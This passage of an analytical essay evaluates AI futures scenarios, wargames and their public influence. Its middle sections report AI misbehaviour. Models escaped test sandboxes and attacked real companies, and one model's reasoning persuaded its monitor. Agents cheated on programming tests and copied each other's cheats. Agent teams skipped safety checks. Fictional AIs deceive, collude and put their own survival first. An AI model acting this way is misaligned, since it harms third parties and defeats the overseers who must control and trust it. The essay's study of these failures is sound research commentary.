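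The race between players is weak evidence about the real world, because the designers chose rival countries and companies as the roles. How players running companies treat governments is more informative. Schelling thought games were good at exposing the difference between what people say and what they do, and here players apparently discover for themselves that they can reassure a regulator and then spend the safety money on something else. A regulator could therefore ask companies to report their safety spending as well as their promises.

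Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. If so, an average over 43 games is of little use to someone who knows which party is in office. He also said the team had tried hard to shorten the game, but "it just doesn't work". An abbreviated version takes about three hours. Players of the online version tend to lose interest or answer their email.

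### Playing the AI

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise. He says each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months at the pace of *AI 2027*. One other player acts as the US president, and another represents the entire AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

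Using dice is a sensible way to handle a question that nobody can answer, and it prevents the designers from always getting the AI they expect. Adler also mentions that he isn't a superintelligence, and dice can't solve that problem. A human player can only use plans that a human can think of. When the AI becomes much smarter than its player, the umpire has to decide what it could achieve, so the game depends increasingly on the umpire's opinion.

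In another AI wargame, the players shut down an openly rogue AI in every country by unplugging the servers, but they still lost. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player's account, the shutdown took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The delay is a useful finding because a government could measure how long it would take to find and disconnect the relevant computers. The rest of the defeat is less convincing because nobody played it out. The players largely agreed afterwards that the AI would probably find some way to gain power, perhaps one they would never think of. They may be right, but the ending reflects what they already believed.

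A player in two variants of the AI Futures Project's exercise reported very different results. When the US government was competent and very worried about AI, it led an international pause and the humans won easily. When China was the competent and worried one, the AI won easily, because China had too little computing power to make an unwilling United States accept a deal. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and wanted to try again. One game of each variant is too few to tell whether the AI won the second because China's position was weak or because its player was cautious. Like Cygnus, the second game also started late, only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to try anything slow.

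That game also produced two ideas specific enough to use. The companies' safety tests looked for outrageous behavior, but the AI sought power within certain ethical limits, so it passed. Test designers can check whether their own tests would catch such an AI. Later, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centers, which made Taiwan more important. Suppose Taiwanese factories add 3% to the world's stock of AI chips each month. If an attack destroys 70% of the stock, the same output adds 10% a month to what is left. Countries that attack data centers to end a race might therefore create a new reason to fight over Taiwan. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had missed this kind of link.

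We don't know how often these games produce such ideas. *AI 2027* gives the approximate number of exercises that informed it, but doesn't list what happened in each.

### A day after at RAND

RAND's exercises simulate a meeting of the president's most senior national security advisers, set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and they discuss what to recommend. In the second, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record which questions the players argue about, which capabilities they wish they had, and which plans they need.

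*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents with no known motives carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

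In all four runs, the players got stuck on who was behind the cyberattack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in a coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The government couldn't prepare to fight China while cooperating closely with it. Identifying the source of a cyberattack is an old problem, but the scenario adds a case in which the main suspect is also the most necessary partner. The players also looked for actions that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

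The players also lacked basic information. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad categories. They doubted that the government could find all the dangerous machines or shut down only those. Some suggested physical off switches. In the two runs where players discussed what the government should have done beforehand, they worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

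Other RAND exercises have similar results. In *Two Moonshots*, China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, and an American company then announces that it has already built it. The players wanted to know whether either claim was credible. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who worried most about China recommended speeding up, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The six runs are therefore clear evidence of how players' beliefs led to their policy recommendations, but not of which beliefs are correct.

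In *Viral Uplift*, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups try to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants, across ten runs of the exercise, gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Public health experts had been asking for both long before AI became a concern. The players were less sure about whether AI fundamentally changes the danger from biological weapons, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

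The European version comes closest to a subject that governments avoid, their own role in a crisis. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila ran it with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly funded its developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that acting against the company would have meant admitting the government's own failure. Officials had to rely on the company's account of the risks, and they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. In the second turn, an equally capable open model appears with few safeguards, so pressure on the first company no longer solves the problem.

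### Who plays, who rules and who takes notes

Of the 50 participants in *Robot Insurgency*, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organizations. In the third run, such analysts made up 11 of the 12 players, and nine of them were junior. RAND also invited people from many government agencies, but most of the players came from the same profession as the designers, and some from the same organization. Players like these can find mistakes in a plan, but they are less likely to think of something that never occurred to the designers. An electricity grid operator or a criminal hacker might be better at that.

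RAND's note-taking also affects the results. Its notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans, including ones that players only imply, so nearly every run will add to the list. The notes have no separate category for results that surprised the organizers. Intelligence Rising's published lessons likewise mostly cover recurring events. Recurring results look more reliable, but an organizer who reports only those will leave out the move that one player makes once, which is the subject of Schelling's argument. Organizers could write down what they expect before each game and publish how the results differed. That would also make it harder to claim afterwards that a game had predicted something.

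Even the recurring results are less certain than they seem. Something that happens in half of all possible runs has about a 6% chance of happening in all of the first four. The runs also aren't independent, because every group gets nearly the same briefing. In games with more freedom, the outcome depends heavily on a tired facilitator who has a minute to decide whether a cyberattack works. One person who played both the AI Futures Project's game and a 90-minute alternative complained about such quick rulings in both, and learned about as much from the shorter one.

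Most of the games leave no public record. Girven of RAND says the organization had run 52 exercises on nine scenarios by October 2025, taking more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The reports on *Two Moonshots*, *Robot Insurgency*, *Viral Uplift* and economic disruption together cover 46 runs. Some secrecy is reasonable, since officials speak more freely when nobody will quote them. But if organizers choose which games to write up, outsiders can't tell whether a striking result happened once in five games or once in two hundred.

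Someone could already check whether governments act on the published results, as the Covid-19 Inquiry did with the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus. The American players wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and a way to shut down specific machines. The European officials wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Someone can check whether each of these exists, and each could have a named official responsible for it. If organizers find the same gaps in a future exercise, they should report how long the government has known about them.

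## AI problems of 2025 and 2026 that earlier scenarios did or did not contain

People who grade a scenario usually start with its predictions, so they never count the problems it left out. In a reverse test, they would start with problems that became prominent later and look for them in earlier scenarios. A first attempt can use four recent problems: chatbots that flatter users and reinforce delusions, AI models that broke into real systems during tests, cheating that spreads between AI agents, and weak checking in teams of agents. The first two have already harmed people or companies, while the evidence for the other two comes mostly from experiments.

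The main texts to search are the 2021 story and *AI 2027*. A problem counts as present in outline if a story briefly describes how it comes about, and in detail if later events or decisions depend on it.

### Chatbots that agree too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users found that the new version praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Over the following months, journalists and psychiatrists described people whose chatbots had encouraged grandiose or paranoid beliefs, sometimes for weeks.

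*AI 2027*, published three weeks before the update, outlines the flattery problem. Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear, and Agent-3 agrees with a user's political opinions if it knows them. In the story this is mainly a problem for safety research. When OpenBrain's staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race, its answer sounds measured to them, but they learn little from it about whether they can trust Agent-3. By July 2027, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend, but the story doesn't show a chatbot encouraging anyone's delusions.

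In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, companies train chatbots to move users toward views the companies prefer, whereas GPT-4o moved toward its users' views. The story's lonely man who thinks his chatbot is conscious is close to the real cases, but his chatbot doesn't flatter him into believing it.

Both parts of the problem, flattery and delusions, were already in print. *AI 2027* links to a 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers found that language models repeat users' political views back to them. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He attributed this risk to the way a chatbot feels like a person even to someone who knows it isn't one, and had not yet connected it to flattery.

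Scenario writers may have missed chatbot users' delusions because their stories follow people who can change the plot, and someone talking to a chatbot alone doesn't affect the race with China.

### Models that treated the real internet as a test

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had been doing exercises that required breaking into a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another published malicious software that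 ran on 15 outside systems. A third broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

At first Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, since the models had mostly written that everything was simulated. In September it reported a fourth incident and revised that view. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the software, from various points in the record with edited evidence. The model mentioned possible harm more often when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, but it mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies shown the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

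This is good evidence against the July explanation, which relied on the models' reports of their own beliefs. It also points to a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

Better network settings would have prevented these four incidents, but they wouldn't solve the whole problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model also took unauthorized actions.

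In *AI 2027*, the safety tests of Agent-2 measure its hacking ability without causing any harm. *AI 2027* also describes deliberate escapes as possible but not the most likely path. Its main story has no accident in which a model attacks outsiders while doing its assigned exercise, and neither does the 2021 story, where staged tests produce only confusing results. The 2023 British scenarios included the fear that an AI might recognize its tests. In the 2026 incidents, models instead mistook the real world for a test and did harm there.

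Researchers had come closer. In 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy warned that testing a very capable AI might itself be unsafe, and surveyed ways to contain it. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that when the target of a hacking exercise failed to start, its o1 model found a misconfiguration in the system running the test and used it to get the answer. The model didn't reach any outside company, but a writer in early 2025 could have asked what would happen if the same mistake gave a model access to the internet.

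A writer who asks what each actor would do next would not naturally think of that question, because nobody decided to connect these models. To find it, someone would have had to write down how the equipment was set up, as with the cables at Browns Ferry. Anthropic admits that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, although it had seen milder versions of the same behavior.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

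The third problem is reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

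Rejecting cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The effect of a warning from an honest teammate depended on its timing. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labeled the earlier cheat, and 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it.

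Agents seem to have taken the system's acceptance of their code as permission to cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. A developer might therefore reduce cheating by changing one sentence in the instructions, as well as by hiding examples of cheating.

The experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread this way, but weak evidence of how often it does in ordinary use. About 80% of the 20,111 agents used the same OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

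*AI 2027* describes cheating by a single model in detail. Agent-3 uses statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. OpenBrain also trains thousands of copies to do research together and scores them on how impressive the result is, a setup in which it seems a cheat could easily spread. But the story treats the copies as a collective with shared flaws, so no copy needs to learn cheating from another. Vaid's agents were often identical copies too, yet what they saw in the record strongly affected their behavior.

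The 2021 story also has many AI calls working together, but they fail by getting distracted. Outside scenario writing, Lewis Hammond and colleagues had published a general report in February 2025 on the risks of interacting AI agents. Vaid also cites three earlier studies from 2026 in which reward hacking passed between agents.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average, but they couldn't meet both. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge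 cost $500, so the lowest possible average was (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445, which is $445 over the limit.

When a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running Claude Mythos Preview, wrote software, the share of cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than for software written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the two least capable. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a team is safe because the same model did well alone, or because the team did well on another task.

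Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although they explained the news task less well. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a shared safety document. All five models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

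Checking also fails in *AI 2027*, but there it fails because weaker models monitor stronger ones that outwit them, and Agent-4 later colludes with its successor. In the experiments, the agents were equally capable and had the same goals, but each kept to its own part of the work. A smarter monitor might help OpenBrain but not a team in which nobody is responsible for the finished product. Neither story contains this mechanism, which psychologists had studied in people since the bystander experiments of 1968. Earlier in 2026, a paper by several of the same researchers had reported less safe behavior by AI teams.

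### The results

| Problem | 2021 story | *AI 2027*, main story | Earlier source outside scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots flatter users | Absent | In outline | Yes, 2022 |
| Chatbots reinforce delusions | Absent | Absent | Yes, 2023 |
| Models enter real systems during tests | Absent | Absent | In part, 2016 and 2024 |
| Cheating spreads between agents | Absent | Absent | In general terms, 2025; directly, 2026 |
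| Teams of agents check less | Absent | Absent | For people, 1968; for AI, 2026 |

These ratings are the author's judgments, and some are debatable. For example, the chatbots in the 2021 scenario learn to talk about their feelings in whatever way users reward, which another reader might count as a rough description of flattery.

The last column also makes scenarios look worse than they are, because it draws on everything researchers have published, while the two columns before it cover one story each. At least one of those thousands of papers will have mentioned almost any problem. It would be fairer to compare *AI 2027* with a single report of similar length from early 2025.

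### Fifty-three predictions

An independent tracker checks 53 predictions from *AI 2027* against events. In April 2026 its author rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The author argues that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Coding scores were behind the scenario's schedule, but Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before Agent-2 reaches a similar level in the scenario.

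The pattern of risks arriving early and capabilities arriving late is weaker than it sounds. The author counts finding software flaws as a risk and a coding score as a capability, but finding flaws is also a capability. Only three predictions were ahead of schedule, so at most three risks had come early. Forecasts about security and government also tend to be vaguer than forecasts of benchmark scores, which makes them easier to confirm. By November, the AI Futures Project thought AI was speeding up research at Anthropic more than it did in the story, so at least one important capability was no longer late.

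The tracker also can't detect an omission. Even if all 53 predictions came true, the list would contain nothing about delusions or misconfigured tests.

### What a fair sample would look like

The four cases show that problems can become prominent without appearing in the best-known scenarios, even when the material for them was available. They can't show how often this happens, because they are hand-picked, recent and well-documented problems. A different selection could have made the scenarios look much better. For example, *AI 2027* includes both the theft of AI models and the restriction of a model because of its hacking ability. Even if the four cases were a random sample, finding none of them in detail would be compatible with the scenarios containing about half of all such problems.

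A fair sample would come from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a public database of AI incidents. Researchers would draw perhaps 40 problems at random from the two years after a scenario came out, and describe each mechanism in one sentence before reading the scenario. Two people who didn't know what result anyone hoped for would then search the scenario and a non-fiction report of the same date and length. If they found 10 of the 40 in the scenario, the true share would probably be between 14% and 40%, which is imprecise but enough to detect a large difference from the report. They should also count the problems in each text that never occurred, because otherwise a text could score well just by listing as many dangers as possible.

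## How scenarios win attention, and what that attention costs

*AI 2027* spread quickly. In a follow-up, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 viewers of one podcast interview. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and appeared on shows as different as the New York Times' *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's.

Most people who know the story probably watched it rather than read it. According to Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026), a video version they made for 80,000 Hours cost about $160,000, including staff time, and had passed 10 million views by March 2026. By December 2025, people had watched it for 1.4 million hours, or about nine minutes per view, which is less than a third of its length. The producers don't know who watched it or whether those viewers did anything differently afterwards. They guess that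 an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organization's website. By that estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading costs them between about 33 cents and $33.

### Recorded and claimed effects

Vice President Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which is the story's best-recorded effect on an official. An encyclopedia article on the AI Futures Project says Vance reportedly referred to the story's warnings in conversations about international coordination, but it doesn't say who he spoke to. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) write that millions of people have read the story. That may be true by now, but they give no count, and not everyone who visits the website reads the story.

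The influence of *AI 2027* on Congress is harder to establish. At a House hearing in June 2025, one member asked about the risks of automated AI research, and another asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and leave the rest of the world to contain it. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes this level of awareness as unthinkable a few months earlier. The timing is consistent with *AI 2027* having influenced the members, but nobody quoted from the hearing mentions it. One witness had testified about superintelligence, and another member brought up an experiment in which Claude blackmailed its developers, so the members had other sources for their questions.

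There is no public record of a government changing a policy because of the story. Its clearest effects are on forecasters, who now compare events with its timeline.

### Why absorbing stories persuade

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments in which people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The readers who felt most absorbed afterwards held beliefs closer to the story's, for example about how much freedom such patients should have. They also marked fewer passages as seeming false. It made no difference whether Green and Brock presented the story as fact or fiction. But they mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, so some readers may have been absorbed because they already agreed.

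In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined many such experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding beliefs that matched it. If half the people in an experiment held such a belief, that correlation would correspond to about 58.5% of those who got the story and 41.5% of those who didn't. This effect is small, but it could matter across millions of readers. Their results were mixed on whether people discount fiction.

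Tom van Laer and colleagues found in 2014 that readers absorbed in a story have fewer critical thoughts. Changes that make a scenario more exciting may therefore make its readers worse at finding mistakes, so it would be sensible to show reviewers a plainer draft first. Absorbed readers may also overestimate how likely the story is, as people often do when they have imagined an event in detail.

### Familiar ideas in a new form

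Someone who reread the 2021 story after *AI 2027* came out found the older story remarkably accurate. The same reader found *AI 2027* ordinary, because it seemed to reflect what people well informed about AI already expected, and wondered whether an expert in 2021 would have found the older story just as ordinary.

Kokotajlo partly agreed. People he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him in 2021 that the first story seemed about right. But he thought *AI 2027* was somewhat more cautious, because it had several authors, limited space and more scrutiny, and the team had cut many subplots and unusual ideas. Reviewers remove mistakes, but they may also remove discoveries, since a new idea can easily look like a mistake. The team could publish the ideas it cut.

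A story can also make one view of AI seem like the only one. Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival view in the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it.

| | *AI 2027* | "AI as Normal Technology" |
| --- | --- | --- |
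| Where the important changes happen | Inside AI companies | Wherever people adopt AI |
| How long they take | Months, once AI does the research | Decades for most of the economy |
| Main dangers | Misaligned AI, or a few people controlling AI | Accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power |
| What deserves priority | Watching and slowing the leading companies | Making society more resilient |

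The priorities can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI-written phishing by improving email filters than by restricting models, because they think restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and soon overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. METR's findings at Anthropic support the AI Futures Project on the speed of research, but they don't show how quickly a hospital can reorganize.

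In November 2025, members of both teams published a list of points they agreed on, including that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The case for monitoring internal AI research therefore doesn't depend on believing the scenario.

### What critics can do with a story

Kokotajlo told Collier that people often talk past each other when they use abstractions such as "fast takeoff", and that they would understand each other better if each could point to a story. The responses to *AI 2027* give this claim some support.

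The team had estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI, and about a year with it. The software engineer Steve Newman objected that nearly every part of the research would have to speed up enormously. If even 2% of the work continued at its normal pace, that part alone would take two years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI better than the best humans at everything wouldn't have to wait for people, so the serious bottleneck would be computing power. That narrowed the question to how much more a superhuman researcher could learn from the same chips. Greenblatt guessed that the best employees use chips about ten times as well as the median employee, and that an AI ahead of the best employees by twice that gap might use chips a hundred times as well as they do.

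This advanced the argument, but the numbers came from a forecast that accompanied the story, and an ordinary report could have included them.

Other objections do depend on the story. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 doesn't resist when the staff catch it in the hopeful ending, since it could probably read their discussions. Kokotajlo had noticed this problem and left it in, partly because Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but bad at office politics. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), objected to the darker ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He thought the same advances should also have given people much better defenses, such as air filters and rapid tests.

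A story with dates also commits its writers to claims that others can check, as Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading shows. The team predicted, for example, that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. The team also invited bets, and Jan Kulveit, the lead author of "Gradual Disempowerment", bet $800 against its $100 that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than the 2021 story. The bet makes sense for Kulveit only if he is at least 89% sure he will win. But the team complained that most of the bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. The hundreds of other details apparently led to few disagreements that anyone wanted to bet on.

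Kokotajlo's third reply to critics is that they should write their own scenario, and few have. At least two people outside the team have done so, David Abecassis and a writer called Yitzi. In Yitzi's version, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen and said it left out such shocks because each was unlikely on its own. It has also published more scenarios, including one by Steven Veld about several superhuman AIs competing for control. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five contrasting futures, but they were written to test policies, not to respond to *AI 2027*.

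Two rival scenarios from outsiders is a small number for a story with so many readers and a $2,500 prize. One forum user argued that it is unreasonable to ask critics for a whole scenario when they object to only one step. Another warned that the request might drive useful critics away, though nobody has measured whether it does.

### Does one story crowd out other problems?

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that stories about superintelligence influence where money goes. It cites OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI and $336 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. This funding shows that funders take the subject seriously, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to problems such as discrimination. OpenAI's grants also began in 2023, before *AI 2027* was published, so that scenario can't explain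 them.

The best evidence on public opinion comes from three experiments with 10,800 people, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is reassuring, but a headline is much less absorbing than a story, and officials and journalists have less time to spare than survey respondents, so detailed scenarios could still draw their attention away from immediate harms.

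Video producers, at least, have a clear reason to return to the same story. The team behind the *AI 2027* video spent slightly more on its next video, about a real incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". By December 2025 the Grok video had 2.7 million views and the *AI 2027* video had 8.9 million, though the *AI 2027* video had been out about three months longer. The BBC World Service also had an unusually popular video about *AI 2027*.

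### A year in the title

There is good evidence that people remember the date as a firm prediction. The New York Times published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note to its website saying that it didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, and in January 2026 it published a post correcting misunderstandings about its forecasts.

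Even a careful interviewer can turn a probability into a date. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) reported that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. A few paragraphs later, the introduction says that he "of course, expects superintelligence next year", without giving a probability. He may well expect that, since he had recently moved his forecasts earlier. A range of years in the scenario's title would have been clumsier but probably more accurate.

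It is too early to say whether the team will lose credibility if the events it forecast for 2027 don't happen that year. People may ignore its later warnings, or they may forgive a forecast that was a year or two early. Surveying officials now and again in 2028 could help answer this.

### Stories about races

Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. One critic concluded that the story had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. Most of its plot concerns an arms race, and only the American AI turns out to be safe, so a reader can easily conclude that safety means beating China. Another reader thought it a great success that a vice president hadn't simply dismissed the idea.

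Vance's answer can't settle this, because American officials had worried about Chinese technology for years before 2025. The team denies that it was recommending a race. Its *AI 2040* describes a deal with China instead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. According to Rodriguez and Cox, his reason is that China's progress depends heavily on America's, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

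The story also reached China, where the news site The Paper and the financial site Sina Finance carried an article about it under a headline about a doomsday timeline. Nobody has shown that the coverage made anyone there want to race. Researchers could test the concern by giving some readers a version of the story without the Chinese company, then asking all the readers about a pause.

### Stories that AI systems read

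Developers train language models on text from the internet, including stories about hostile AI. A model might learn from these stories that advanced AIs are hostile. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks and another on invented documents saying that it never does, and the first copy cheated more.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives several reasons for continuing to write scenarios. Further training on how to behave removed most of the cheating in the experiment. The researchers had added the documents in a separate step, which probably gave the documents more influence than they would have had among billions of other pages. One more story is a tiny part of an AI's training data, and developers can leave such stories out.

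The point about further training now looks weaker. In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues reported training models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI behavior. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training made these effects smaller but didn't remove them. The models were small, and the researchers had greatly increased the number of such documents, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of any single scenario. Still, a scenario writer could easily mark the text so that developers can filter it out.

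### Citrini's memo and the stock market

Citrini Research published its memo about a crisis in 2028 on Sunday, February 22, 2026. In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas says it moved the Dow Jones index by 821 points the next day. IBM fell almost 13%, the investment firm KKR 9% and the delivery company DoorDash 6.6%. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2008, had shared the memo. Estimates of how many times it was viewed on X range from 16 million to more than 20 million, though scrolling past a post can count as a view.

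News organizations were more cautious about the cause. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the memo may have partly caused the fall, and Fortune (2026) says it seemingly sparked the volatility. Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. President Trump had just announced new tariffs, and Anthropic had said that Claude could modernize programs in COBOL, an old language important to IBM's business.

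Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the reaction with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The comparison may fit better than Krugman intended. Historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and accounts of this reaction may be exaggerated too, because reports of a story's powerful effects attract readers.

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, had described the memo's central mechanism in a 2009 book, arguing that automation could destroy consumer demand by taking away people's wages. Citrini used the name "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households, which therefore stop spending. The memo added a date, falls in share prices and a list of vulnerable businesses, which gave investors something to trade on.

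They also gave critics something to attack. Within days, Fortune reported on a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities that used current economic data. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) is a counter-essay to the memo.
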